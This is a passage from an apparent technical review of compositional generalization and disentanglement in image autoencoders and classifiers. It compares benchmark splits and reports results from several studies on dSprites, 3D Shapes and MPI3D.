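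Results from Commutative LieGroupVAE, a model designed to learn how factors transform an image, also support this. The model passed the floor-and-wall test but failed the tests with pills and with squares on the right.

Interaction does not explain every result, however. In the recombination-to-element test, every model drew the ellipses, even though these combined shape with position, size and orientation, all of which interact. The rows for circles are a clearer example. Horizontal and vertical position jointly determine which pixels a circle covers, so they interact wherever the circle is, but the model drew circles in the hidden middle patch and failed in the hidden corner. Training circles surrounded the middle patch but bordered the corner on only two sides, so resemblance to nearby training images helped much more in the middle.

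The models succeeded in the middle with one shape but not with two. When training included squares everywhere but no triangles in the middle patch, the models failed to redraw triangles there, perhaps because training on squares had given them a familiar but wrong answer for that position. In the corner, the error rose much less with two shapes than with circles alone, presumably because training on squares had at least taught the models to draw something there.

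Interaction between factors helps to explain why models fail at new combinations of familiar values, but it has little bearing on values that are themselves new, so the extrapolation failures need yet another explanation. In 3D Shapes, floor hue shares almost no pixels with the other factors, but models trained without magenta floors still could not draw one.

### Random splits and richer codes

The Bristol team hid solid blocks of the factor grid, whereas Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022) hid a random nine tenths of its cells in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*. They trained autoencoders on the remaining tenth, froze them, and used 500 labelled images to train a linear model to predict each factor from the internal code. They then tested these predictions on the hidden combinations.

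These results are consistent with the Bristol team's finding that disentanglement does not help. Raising β improved the disentanglement scores on dSprites but made the predictions worse, and setting β to 0, which removes the penalty, usually worked best. Predictions were also better from the layers just before or after the layer meant to hold the separated factors.

Hiding these combinations barely affected the models' performance. For the autoencoder with β = 0, the linear model's classification accuracy was 70.9 per cent on images from the autoencoder's training set and 71.0 per cent on hidden combinations. The mediocre score thus reflects a code that is hard for a linear model to decode, whether or not the combination was hidden.

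The arrangement of the hidden cells probably explains why. In the version of dSprites that Xu and colleagues used, an image away from the edges of the grid has 80 neighbours that show the same shape and differ by at most one step in size, orientation and each position. If each neighbour has a one in ten chance of being in the training set, eight are there on average, and the chance that none is there is 0.9⁸⁰, or about 0.02 per cent. In this respect, a random split that hides 90 per cent of the grid is closer to the recombination-to-element test than to the hidden block of squares, which took up only a sixth of the grid.

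The two teams also measured different abilities. Given the true factor values as input, Xu and colleagues' linear model predicted all the factors perfectly. The Bristol decoder, given the same kind of input, could not draw a square on the right. A perfectly disentangled code is therefore ideal for predicting factors but doesn't guarantee that a decoder can draw unseen combinations of them.

The best code in this comparison came from an "emergent language" autoencoder and was not disentangled in the usual sense. The encoder turns the image into a message of up to about ten symbols from a learned vocabulary, and the decoder reconstructs the image from that message. Using the output of the decoder's first stage, the linear model reached 99.9 per cent accuracy on hidden combinations. Larger vocabularies generally improved the results, which suggests that the code's capacity matters.

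Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) pursued that idea in *Vector-based Representation is the Key* by giving each factor a vector instead of a single number. They kept the random split and the 500 labels, and compared the single-number and vector versions of four methods. The table shows their results on 3D Shapes, with the single-number result before each arrow and the vector result after it.

| Method | Disentanglement score | R² on hidden combinations | Accuracy on hidden combinations |
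|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.39 → 0.96 |
| β-TCVAE (penalises dependence between variables) | 0.65 → 0.31 | 0.45 → 0.87 | 0.47 → 0.98 |
| SAE (feeds each variable into a different decoder layer) | 0.87 → 0.63 | 0.72 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.98 |
| VCT (transformer with one token per factor) | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.56 → 0.91 | 0.58 → 0.80 |

The vector versions did better on hidden combinations in every case, while disentanglement rose in one case, stayed about the same in another and fell clearly in two. Copying a trained model's single numbers into longer vectors left the scores unchanged, so extra length alone does not explain the gains. The longer codes must therefore have carried more information, or carried it in a form a linear model could use more easily.

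Yang and colleagues take a more favourable view of disentanglement than the other two teams. Among vector models that differed only in their random starting point, the more disentangled ones tended to classify hidden combinations more accurately, though disentanglement was not linked to R². Because random splits reduce ordinary autoencoders' performance so little, these gains are weak evidence about composition, and they do not establish that a vector code would help a decoder draw squares in a region where it had never drawn any.

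### Training data in which factors are correlated

Hiding a block of combinations also makes the factors correlated in training. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, studied correlation directly, with 4,260 trained models. In one set-up on 3D Shapes, larger objects tended to appear from larger viewing angles. The probability of values *c*₁ and *c*₂ occurring together was proportional to

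exp(−(*c*₁ − α*c*₂)² / 2σ²),

where α puts the two factors on the same scale and a smaller σ makes the correlation tighter.

When object size and angle were tightly correlated, the models mixed them. One variable typically followed the main trend, from small objects at small angles to large objects at large angles, and another captured departures from that trend. On a measure of how hard two factors are to separate, size and angle scored 0.38 at the tightest correlation and 0.08 with no correlation. The median score for uncorrelated pairs of factors was 0.09 at the tightest setting.

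Träuble and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, standard training favors this mixing. A VAE assumes that its internal variables are independent. If each variable stood for one factor, the model would assign probability to every pairing of size and angle, including large objects at small angles, which the training data lack. A model that matches the data perfectly must therefore mix the factors. The same effect probably influenced the ordinary VAEs in the Bristol experiments, but it can't explain the failure of the decoder that received true factor values, or of the models that the composition task had forced to separate the factors.

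Mixing the factors did not prevent composition, either. Even the most disentangled of the 180 models trained with the strongest correlation still mixed size and angle, but when the team gave it large objects at small angles, it reconstructed them correctly. Its encoder placed them where they would fall if the grid of familiar combinations were extended in straight lines. The Bristol team's models had failed to compose even though their codes were disentangled.

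The difference may again depend on which factors the experimenters chose. Viewing angle mostly changes the room around the object, so it interacts less with size than shape does with position. Size and angle also have a natural order, so the encoder can continue a trend, but the team saw similar behaviour with object colour, where order means little. The evidence for composition comes from inspecting a few models closely, without error scores, so it is much weaker than the evidence that correlation mixes the factors.

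The mixing was fairly easy to undo. With 100 labelled images, the team could re-express the two mixed variables as size and angle, which cut the score for that pair from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differ in a single factor, without labels showing which one, often gave perfect disentanglement even though the pairs followed the same correlation.

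## Seventeen learning methods tested on four datasets

Montero and colleagues mostly tested whether a model could redraw an image. Schott and colleagues set a simpler task, in which the model only has to report an image's factor values, so the results don't depend on how well a decoder can draw. In 2021 they trained more than 2,000 models, covering 17 methods and four datasets, which took about 20,000 GPU hours.

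### The methods

Four of the methods learn to encode an image as ten numbers without labels. The β-VAE trains on single images. Ada-GVAE, SlowVAE and PCL train on pairs of related images, which is called weak supervision because each pair provides a hint about which factors can change separately. The two images in an Ada-GVAE pair differ in only one factor, while those in a SlowVAE or PCL pair resemble neighbouring video frames, in which most factors barely change. The team then froze each encoder and used labelled images to train a small network, the *readout*, to predict the factor values from the ten numbers.

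Ten more methods are networks that learn to predict the factor values directly from labelled images. They include a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which treats the image as a list of pixels; a small convolutional network (CNN); and the much deeper ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and DenseNet. CoordConv receives the coordinates of every pixel as extra input, and a spatial transformer learns to shift, rotate and rescale the image before analysing it. Two networks have rotation built into their filters, and the remaining one treats the pixels as an unordered set.

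The last three methods are ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and DenseNet again, this time pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then trained further on the benchmark.

### The datasets and the splits

Three of the datasets are dSprites, 3D Shapes and the photographed version of MPI3D. The team made the fourth, CelebGlow, with Glow, an image generator trained on photographs of celebrities. Starting from 1,000 random faces, they varied each one over six steps of smiling, six of blondness and six of age, which gave 216 versions of each face and 216,000 images. These factors are less exact than those of the other datasets, such as the position of a rendered square, because "older" means whatever Glow changes along a direction that someone labelled as age.

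For each dataset, the team compared a random split with systematic splits for composition, interpolation and extrapolation. Every split put about 30 per cent of the images in the training set, so if a model scores lower on a systematic split than on the random one, a smaller training set is not the reason.

On dSprites, the interpolation split removes two of the six sizes and seven of the 32 horizontal positions, spread over the range, and does the same for vertical position and orientation. The extrapolation split removes the two largest sizes, the seven positions furthest to the right, and the top values of the other two factors. A test image has at least one removed value and may have several. The composition split keeps a training image only if its orientation, horizontal position or vertical position has one of its lowest values, so no training image has higher values for all three factors.

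### The scores

The table gives R² scores multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect.

| Dataset | Split | SlowVAE | CNN | ResNet-50 | DenseNet | ResNet-50, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | random | 86.7 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 92.2 | 93.6 |
| dSprites | composition | 20.7 | 33.1 | 56.5 | 65.4 | 49.7 |
| dSprites | interpolation | 82.8 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 82.5 |
| dSprites | extrapolation | 66.7 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 64.4 | 62.0 |
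| 3D Shapes | random | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 3D Shapes | composition | 97.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| 3D Shapes | interpolation | 87.4 | 97.3 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.3 |
| 3D Shapes | extrapolation | 32.8 | 48.9 | 62.8 | 48.5 | 46.1 |
| MPI3D | random | 89.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| MPI3D | composition | −16.6 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 44.0 | 23.8 |
| MPI3D | interpolation | −10.9 | 26.3 | 29.4 | 54.6 | 43.6 |
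| MPI3D | extrapolation | −31.5 | 18.3 | 22.0 | 7.0 | 54.1 |

Performance on the random split is a poor guide to performance on the other three. ResNet-50 identified the factors of the MPI3D photographs perfectly when the test images were a random sample of the grid, but it scored below 30 on every systematic split.

The claim that neural networks interpolate but do not extrapolate or compose fits the dSprites results fairly well. ResNet-50's score there fell by about 10 points on interpolation and by about 36 each on composition and extrapolation. Eleven of the 17 methods scored lower on composition than on extrapolation, although a few of these differences are tiny.

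The summary is only partly right for 3D Shapes, where only extrapolation failed, with a best score of 67.8. Sixteen of the 17 methods scored above 93 on composition, and the exception was the network that treats pixels as an unordered set. On MPI3D, composition, interpolation and extrapolation all failed. The best of the 17 methods reached 49.0 on composition, 72.2 on interpolation and 54.1 on extrapolation, and three methods had negative interpolation scores. CelebGlow was between these extremes, with ResNet-50 scoring 79.5 on composition, 89.3 on interpolation and 48.6 on extrapolation.

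Schott and colleagues suggest that 3D Shapes is easy because its layout is fixed, so a network can read each colour from the same spot in every image. In MPI3D, it must find the tip of the robot arm before it can read the colour of the object there. This fits the later finding by Montero and colleagues that models can handle unseen combinations of factors that do not interact. However, the composition splits exclude different kinds of combination from training in different datasets, so the results are not directly comparable.

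The interpolation test on MPI3D is also partly unfair. The networks predict every factor as a number, and MPI3D numbers its background colours 0 for purple, 1 for sea green and 2 for salmon. A network that has seen only purple and salmon backgrounds can't learn from them that sea green counts as 1. The same is true of the hidden object colour, blue, which MPI3D numbers between red and brown. However, this can't explain most of the failure. Assuming the seven factors count equally, a network would still score about 79 if it mistook every hidden blue for white (the largest possible error among the trained colours), got every hidden background wrong by one step and made no other mistakes. The composition test hides no colours, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

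### Which factors the models get wrong

Schott and colleagues tested whether an unfamiliar value of one factor also affects predictions of the other factors. For example, a network trained only on small hearts might get just the size of a large heart wrong, or also its position, even when that position is familiar. They selected the test images with exactly one value absent from training and scored that factor separately from the others.

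The models still predicted the familiar factors almost as well as on the random split, although the results varied more between models. Most of the error was in the unfamiliar factor. The team calls this behaviour "modular", meaning only that errors in one factor do not spread to predictions of the others. For interpolation on 3D Shapes, the models made hardly any errors and predicted both kinds of factor about as well as on the random split.

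This result should be interpreted with care because, by the definition of the MPI3D extrapolation split, about 39 per cent of its test images have more than one unfamiliar value. A rough calculation suggests that models also predict the familiar factors less accurately on those images. The calculation uses two hypothetical models that predict every familiar factor perfectly. When a value lies beyond the training range, one predicts the average of the training values and the other predicts the nearest training value. The table shows what they would score on the full extrapolation test if all factors count equally.

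| Model | 3D Shapes | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary model that answers with the training average | 23 | 31 |
| Imaginary model that answers with the nearest trained value | 92 | 78 |
| ResNet-50 | 62.8 | 22.0 |

On 3D Shapes, ResNet-50 lies between the two. On MPI3D it does worse than both, so it must have either predicted familiar factors incorrectly or made predictions for unfamiliar ones that were worse than the average. Camera height is a likely cause. Schott and colleagues found that an unfamiliar camera height had a particularly large effect on MPI3D scores, and noted that moving the camera changes where everything else appears in the image.

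The comparison also shows that a model can get a high overall extrapolation score without extrapolating. On 3D Shapes, a model that never predicted a value outside its training range could score 92, because most factor values in the test images were seen in training and the errors on the rest are only a few steps. Scores in the 60s therefore reflect worse performance than they seem to.

### Predictions pulled toward the training average

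To describe how the models fail at extrapolation, Schott and colleagues compared each prediction with the average value in training. For an image *x* and an unfamiliar factor *j*, they computed

*r* = |*f*(*x*)ⱼ − ȳⱼ| / |*y*ⱼ − ȳⱼ|,

where *f*(*x*)ⱼ is the prediction, *y*ⱼ the true value and ȳⱼ the training average. The ratio is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a prediction equal to the average.

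Object size in 3D Shapes has eight values, numbered 0 to 7. The extrapolation split keeps 0 to 5 for training, and these average 2.5. If the true size is 7 and the model predicts 4, the prediction is 1.5 from that average and the true value is 4.5 from it. This gives *r* = 1.5/4.5, or about 0.33, which means the prediction is only a third as far from the average as it should be.

Across all the supervised and pretrained networks and all four datasets, most values of *r* were between 0 and 1, and few were 1 or more. The team concludes that models asked to extrapolate predict values closer to the training average than the true values are.

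A model can have a ratio below 1 without its predictions being pulled toward the average. In the example, a model that always answered 5, the largest trained size, would have a ratio of 0.56, even though its predictions would be at the edge of the training range. The ratio also ignores direction, so predictions of 1 and 4 both give 0.33. The 3D Shapes scores are stronger evidence of such a pull. ResNet-50 predicts familiar values there almost perfectly, so it could score 62.8, far below 92, only if many of its predictions were well inside the training range.

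The networks also made similar mistakes. On dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D, the predictions of any two models for the unfamiliar factors had a correlation of at least 0.57, while their correlation with the true values was −0.48 or lower, so predictions tended to be lower where the true value was higher. On 3D Shapes, this may be partly because hues form a circle. The last hues in the list are purples and pinks, which look similar to the red at its start, so a network that relies on visual similarity will give them a number that is too low. Sizes and camera heights don't wrap around, so this can't fully explain the pattern. CelebGlow was a partial exception, since some models' predictions had a weak positive correlation with the true values.

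### Ruling out other causes

To test whether the four methods that use a readout failed because the readout was too simple, the team trained the same small network on the true factor values instead of an encoder's code. Its R² was at least 0.996 on every split of dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D, including extrapolation, and reversing the sign of the values made almost no difference. The readout can extrapolate well when it receives a good code, so the low scores must come from encoders that give hidden images the wrong code. The test does not cover codes that stretch or bend a factor's scale, which some of the methods allow and which would be harder for the readout to decode.

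MPI3D produced the worst results. It is the only one of the four datasets made of real photographs, but the scores changed little when Schott and colleagues repeated the experiments on simplified renderings of the same scenes. On the renderings, ResNet-50 scored 23.4 on composition, compared with 26.3 on the photographs, and 14.9 on extrapolation, compared with 22.0. They think the scene itself is difficult because the arm turns in three dimensions but the image has only two, and a network has to infer the parts of the object that are out of sight.

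On dSprites, most methods still showed large drops when rotations were restricted to avoid ambiguous squares, but some networks improved a lot. ResNet-50's composition score rose from 56.5 to 81.0, while CoordConv and DenseNet reached 99.1 and 97.6, nearly eliminating their drop in composition. The plain CNN still scored only 53.3. On extrapolation, no method scored above 78.4.

Data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images, did not improve the CNNs' extrapolation on average either, though on some datasets their scores varied less. The team erased random patches, added noise, blurred the images and slanted them slightly. They could not use some common alterations, such as shifting the image sideways, because these would change the factors the network has to predict. Varying the training length, network depth and regularization (a penalty that discourages overfitting) also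 did not improve the CNN's results on MPI3D.

Pretraining on ImageNet had mixed effects. On MPI3D it raised the extrapolation scores of all three networks, from 22.0 to 54.1 for ResNet-50, from 20.7 to 41.6 for ResNet-101 and from 7.0 to 38.9 for DenseNet, and it improved interpolation by 12 to 18 points. Its effect on composition was much smaller and less consistent. ResNet-101 gained 11 points on MPI3D, but ResNet-50 lost a little, and on dSprites all three networks scored lower on composition after pretraining. On 3D Shapes, pretraining lowered the extrapolation scores of both ResNets.

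Some of the benefit of pretraining seems to depend on the test images being photographs. On the simplified MPI3D renderings, the pretrained ResNet-50 scored 11.2 on extrapolation, slightly below the version without pretraining, and ResNet-101 showed the same pattern. DenseNet kept its gain. These figures are averages over a few runs that differed widely, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Freezing the pretrained network and training only its last layer gave consistently worse results than training all of it.

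### Disentanglement and the score

Schott and colleagues measured how well the four readout methods separated the factors and found a correlation of 0.63 with their R² scores, or 0.67 when calculated from ranks. This seems at first to contradict the finding by Montero and colleagues that disentanglement does not help.

The correlation is not good evidence that separating the factors makes a model generalize. Its strength varied between datasets and splits, and it was not statistically significant for composition on 3D Shapes. More importantly, the team measured disentanglement on the codes of the test images as well as the training images. An encoder that scrambles the codes of hidden combinations will score lower on disentanglement and give the readout less usable information, so the disentanglement and generalization scores would fall together even if separating the factors in training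 had no benefit.

The four methods also did worse overall on the systematic splits than the networks trained directly on labels. On the composition test for MPI3D, the best of the four scored 10.7, while the plain CNN scored 34.7. SlowVAE, Ada-GVAE and PCL are proven to recover the true factors under certain assumptions, but the proofs apply only to the distribution of the training data. The readout trained on true factor values scored perfectly, so an encoder that also kept the factors separate on hidden images would solve the problem, but none of the methods produced one.

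### A rerun with newer networks

The networks in this benchmark date from 2021 or earlier, and its largest pretrained models are very small by current standards. The closest later study, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets. It added ConvNeXt, a more modern convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer for images. It also changed the task from predicting numbers to choosing among listed values, and counted an answer as correct only if every factor was right. On MPI3D, where networks must predict six factors, one that got each factor right 88 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would score only about 46 per cent.

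The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers on the hardest composition test, in which some held-out images share only one scored factor value with the closest training image.

| Network | dSprites | 3D Shapes | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.7 | 86.6 | 45.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 56.1 | 79.9 | 54.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 35.2 | 88.5 | 39.3 |
| Swin-Base | 37.7 | 83.4 | 37.0 |
| Separate network for each factor | 61.3 | 96.1 | 70.8 |

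All of these networks scored above 99 per cent on familiar combinations. The newer designs have no clear advantage over the older ones, and DenseNet, from the original benchmark, beats both newer designs on two of the three datasets. Training a ResNet-101 for up to 240 times as many steps did not help either.

*Scalable Evaluation* describes its results as similar to those of Schott and colleagues on dSprites and 3D Shapes, but much better on MPI3D. On the easiest composition test, where hidden images differ from training images in as little as one factor, ResNet-50 got 95.1 per cent of the MPI3D images entirely right. The paper cannot identify why its results differ, because the task, the image processing and the networks all changed. The two studies also hid different combinations, and *Scalable Evaluation* trained on about 60 per cent of the images, twice the share in the earlier study.

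The rerun adds little evidence about extrapolation. Every network scored zero or almost zero when a test image had a value absent from training, but a classifier is almost certain to fail here because no training image has that value as its label. The original benchmark had networks predict a number instead, so a correct answer was at least possible.

Pretraining looks worse in the rerun than in the original. On the hardest composition test for MPI3D, DenseNet-121 scored 23.5 per cent when pretrained and 54.9 when trained from scratch, while ResNet-101 scored 27.7 and 42.5. The pretraining used only ImageNet-1k, the smaller version of the ImageNet photograph collection, so these scores provide little evidence about models pretrained on far more data.

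The largest improvement came from giving each factor its own network, so that learning to recognise shape could not interfere with learning to recognise colour. This scored an average of 21 points higher across the datasets than ConvNeXt, the strongest of the ordinary designs. However, it makes the model four to seven times as large and requires a list of the factors in advance. A smaller version separates only the first layer and shares the rest, which adds at most 16 per cent to the size of a ResNet-18. It raised the ResNet-18's score on MPI3D from 41.6 to 54.0 per cent and increased its average across the datasets by 23 points.

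*A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) uses Schott and colleagues' original composition splits for 3D Shapes and MPI3D. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) uses its own tests on MPI3D and reports that ResNet-50 improved when training covered more combinations, but not when it only included more images of the same few.

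## How the choice of held-out combinations changes the result

On the composition test of Schott and colleagues, ResNet-50 scored 100.0 on 3D Shapes, 56.5 on dSprites and 26.3 on MPI3D. These scores are not a reliable ranking of the datasets by difficulty, because the team held out a different kind of combination in each, with the harshest kind in MPI3D.

### Pairs and triples in the hidden corner

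For each dataset, the team chose two to four factors and marked the lowest value or values of each. An image went into the training set if at least one of the chosen factors had a marked value. All other images went into the test set.

| Dataset | Marked values | Share of images in training | Smallest combinations missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | first of 10 floor hues, 10 wall hues, 10 object hues and 15 viewing angles | 32.0% | sets of four values |
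| dSprites | first 4 of 40 orientations, first 3 of 32 horizontal and of 32 vertical positions | 26.1% | sets of three values |
| MPI3D | first 6 of 40 positions of each arm joint | 27.8% | pairs of values |

The share of images used for training can be calculated from the number of marked values. In MPI3D, 34 of the 40 positions of each joint are unmarked, so the training share is 1 − (34/40)², or 27.8 per cent. The paper's table of split sizes lists 27.8 per cent under testing and 72.2 per cent under training. The column headings are probably swapped, because according to the text about 30 per cent of the images are used for training.

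In 3D Shapes, every combination of values for any three of the four chosen factors appears in training, though most combinations of floor, wall and object hue appear only from the first viewing angle. In dSprites, every pair of values appears, but in most image positions, shapes appear at only four of the 40 orientations. In MPI3D, no training image has both joints past their sixth position, which excludes 1,156 of the 1,600 pairs of joint positions.

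The scores fall in the same order as this coverage. On MPI3D, the missing pairs could account for the whole drop. A network could learn from its training images that at least one joint is always near its starting end, and still predict the other five factors perfectly. If all seven factors count equally, this network would score about 47 when it wrongly places one joint among the first six positions, and about −6 when it misplaces both. ResNet-50's score lies between the two.

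Coverage seems to explain only part of the gap. In one experiment, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* hides about 10 per cent of the combinations of one pair of factors at a time, whatever the dataset. With coverage more equal, ResNet-50 averaged 76.5 per cent on the hidden combinations of 3D Shapes and 41.4 per cent on those of MPI3D. MPI3D therefore seems to be harder even when coverage is similar, but 3D Shapes is no longer solved when whole pairs of values are missing.

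The dSprites result is harder to explain by coverage, since most networks did badly even though every pair appears in training. Some improved a lot when Schott and colleagues restricted rotations to less than 90 degrees. This removed the ambiguous squares, but it may also have improved coverage, because only ten of the 40 orientations lie below 90 degrees. The training share for this run is not reported, but if the same four orientations stayed marked, each position would appear at four of the ten, and the share would rise to about 51 per cent. The plain CNN still did badly, so having every pair in training is not enough for every network.

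### Giving each value a fixed number of partners

The experiments in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* vary coverage directly. They use two factors with *n* values each, and every value appears in training with exactly *k* values of the other factor. Value *i* of the first factor appears with values *i*, *i* + 1, and so on up to *i* + *k* − 1 of the second, and the count returns to the start after *n*. With coloured digits, *n* = 4 and *k* = 2, the grid looks like this:

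| | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | training | training | hidden | hidden |
| Digit 1 | hidden | training | training | hidden |
| Digit 2 | hidden | hidden | training | training |
| Digit 3 | training | hidden | hidden | training |

In general there are *nk* training cells and *n*(*n* − *k*) hidden ones, here eight of each. All values are equally common in training, so a model can't fail because one of them is rare. Any other factors, such as position, vary freely, and the model does not have to predict them.

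The team trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five datasets: hearts from dSprites, 3D Shapes, coloured handwritten digits, computer-rendered animals against different backgrounds, and a new set of irregular polygons called FunnySprites. With *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, only three of the nine combinations are hidden. The networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but the paper reports drops of 27 to 95 points on the hidden ones. These figures must refer to the factor that did worse, because in every dataset one of the two factors lost only 3 to 17 points.

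Accuracy on the digits fell by about 78 points to roughly 22 per cent, which is worse than guessing among three digits. The likely reason is the same as in CLEVR-CoGenT. Each colour in this grid occurs with two of the three digits in training, so a network can use colour to rule out the third. In images of held-out combinations, that third digit is always the correct answer.

How much one factor reveals about the other depends on *n* and *k*. If all training cells are equally common, knowing the colour narrows the digit from *n* options to *k*, which provides log₂(*n*/*k*) bits of information. That is 0.58 bits for *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, but only 0.15 for *n* = 10 and *k* = 9. So it makes sense that accuracy on hidden combinations rose when the team increased *k*, and also when it increased *n* while hiding one partner for each value.

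But accuracy also rose when the team increased *n* and left *k* alone, even though this makes colour a better clue to the digit, so a weaker correlation can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a shortcut becomes harder to learn when it consists of many separate exceptions, while reading the digit from its outline stays about as hard as before. Del Río and colleagues similarly found that replacing eight colours with 216 helped models recognise shapes.

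### More images or more combinations

To test whether more data would help, the team trained networks on 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 images of 3D Shapes and of coloured digits, and on up to 120,000 images of dSprites and FunnySprites. With four times as many images, the gap between familiar and held-out combinations was still 60 to 80 points.

This experiment is weaker than it looks because it used *n* = 3 and *k* = 1. With *k* = 1, each digit appears in only one colour. Every 0 might be red, every 1 green and every 2 blue, so the digit and the colour always have matching labels. The images can't show which label refers to which property, however many there are. Training therefore does nothing to make a network answer the two questions differently. On a hidden image the correct labels differ, so at most one of two matching answers can be right. The network's average accuracy should therefore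 be no better than about 50 per cent, and the design accounts for most of the reported gap.

A repeat on the photographs of MPI3D is a fairer test because its training data, with *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, did separate the two factors. More images still did not help, but accuracy improved with more values or more partners per value.

The clearest comparison holds the number of images fixed. The table gives average accuracy on held-out combinations for ResNet-50 and a transformer, both trained from scratch.

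| Dataset | Partners per value | Training images | ResNet-50 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 4 of 10 | 60,000 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| Coloured digits | 8 of 10 | 60,000 | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| FunnySprites | 13 of 14 | 60,000 | 80.1 | 66.0 |
| FunnySprites | 13 of 14 | 120,000 | – | 57.3 |

Doubling the number of partners per digit raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 29 points with no extra images. High coverage doesn't guarantee high accuracy, though. Only 14 of the 196 polygon combinations were held out, and ResNet-50 still got a fifth of the answers wrong. Doubling the number of polygon images made the transformer perform worse, but a single comparison is weak evidence.

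The number of images may still matter in other settings. These networks were already almost perfect on familiar combinations, so they had little left to learn from more images of those combinations.

### What changes inside the network

The team also examined the networks' internal codes at different levels of coverage. It trained a linear classifier on images from all cells, including the hidden ones, to test whether the codes contained the factor values. It then measured how close the codes were to a linearly factored representation, in which the vector for a combination is the sum of one vector per factor value. The R² score in the table measures how well this sum predicts the network's actual vector, so it is not comparable with the benchmark scores of Schott and colleagues.

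| Share of cells in training | Linear classifier trained on all cells | Network's own accuracy on hidden cells | Internal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 10% | below 80% | no better than chance | entangled |
| about 25% to 75% | 100% | 60% to 80% | partly additive |
| above 75% | 100% | above 90% on most datasets | R² above 0.8 |

In the middle row, the code contains enough information to identify both factors in every cell, but the network's output layer, trained only on the familiar cells, often gets the held-out ones wrong. More coverage mainly changes how the network arranges this information, so that a rule learned on familiar cells also works on held-out ones.

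The paper calls these three phases of learning, which suggests sharper boundaries than its evidence supports. The main text starts the middle phase at 25 per cent coverage, the summary starts it at 10 per cent, and accuracy rises steadily between those points. Higher coverage also improved both the additive structure and the accuracy, so these measurements alone can't establish that one causes the other.

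### A common scale of difficulty

*Scalable Evaluation* proposes a way to make tests on different datasets comparable. The experimenter sets a threshold for each factor that the model must predict, and values above it count as high. The experimenter also picks a number *c*, the "compositional similarity index". Images with at most *c* high values go into the training set, and the rest go into the test set.

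Suppose the factors are shape, size and hue. With *c* = 2, the test set contains only images in which all three values are high. With *c* = 1, it also contains images with two high values, so no two high values appear together in training. With *c* = 0, no high value appears in training, so the test requires extrapolation. In general, the most unfamiliar test image shares exactly *c* values with its closest training image.

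The difference between *c* = 1 and *c* = 2 matters because a network may store two factors as a single unit, such as "small cube". That network can still pass with *c* = 2, because small cubes of other hues appear in training. With *c* = 1, training may include no small cubes at all, and only a network that handles shape and size separately can be expected to succeed.

The thresholds change with *c* so that about 60 per cent of the images always remain for training. On 3D Shapes with *c* = 1, the last three of the ten hues count as high, along with the two largest sizes and the last shape. With *c* = 4, the test set contains only images in which all five factors are high, so the thresholds have to be much lower to hold out a similar share.

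This protocol also needs far less computing, because it takes one training run per network instead of the 15 needed to test every pair of six factors separately. Both methods ranked the types of network similarly, but accuracy averaged 11.6 points lower under the new protocol, which hides more data and requires the network to get more factors right at once.

Accuracy mostly rose with *c*, from failure at *c* = 0 to near-perfect scores when no combinations were held out. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, most networks scored close to 100 per cent when *c* was above 1 and struggled only at *c* = 1. The share of data used for training was about the same throughout, so the difference came from whether the networks had seen every pair. The contrast was weaker on MPI3D, where networks had trouble even when all pairs were present.

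The dSprites result seems to conflict with Schott and colleagues' result, since their networks had also seen every pair. However, *Scalable Evaluation* does not test the prediction of orientation, because orientation is ambiguous, and it trains on more than twice the share of images. Seeing pairs in only a few contexts, such as positions at four of 40 orientations, may not be enough for networks to generalize.

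The index also depends on which factors the experimenter counts. In the MPI3D split by Schott and colleagues, every test image matches some training image in everything but one joint. The index is 6 when all seven factors are counted, so *Scalable Evaluation* treats that benchmark as one of the easier kind. It falls to 1, the hardest level of composition, when only the two joints are counted.

### Other choices that change the verdict

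The share of combinations held out is a poor guide to the result unless we also know which ones they are. Xu and colleagues held out a random 90 per cent of all combinations with almost no loss of accuracy. *Scalable Evaluation* includes a test that holds out about 10 per cent of the combinations of two factors. When those factors were shape and size on dSprites, 14 of the 18 ordinary networks scored exactly zero. Unlike random removal, systematic removal creates a rule that a network can learn.

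The result also depends on which factors are paired. Unseen combinations of shape and size were difficult for almost every type of network in every dataset that has both factors, whereas combinations of other pairs, such as wall hue and object size in 3D Shapes, were much easier. A paper that tests only one pair can therefore find that networks generalize well or poorly, depending on the pair it uses.

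The choice of score can also change the result. Suppose a network always gets the colour of a held-out combination right and the digit wrong. Its accuracy is 50 per cent if the score is averaged over the two factors, as in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, but zero if both answers must be right, as in *Scalable Evaluation*. Pixel scores can be even higher when a factor is wrong. If a decoder draws a disc instead of a 16-pixel-wide square of the same area, about 99 per cent of the pixels in a 64-by-64 image are still correct.

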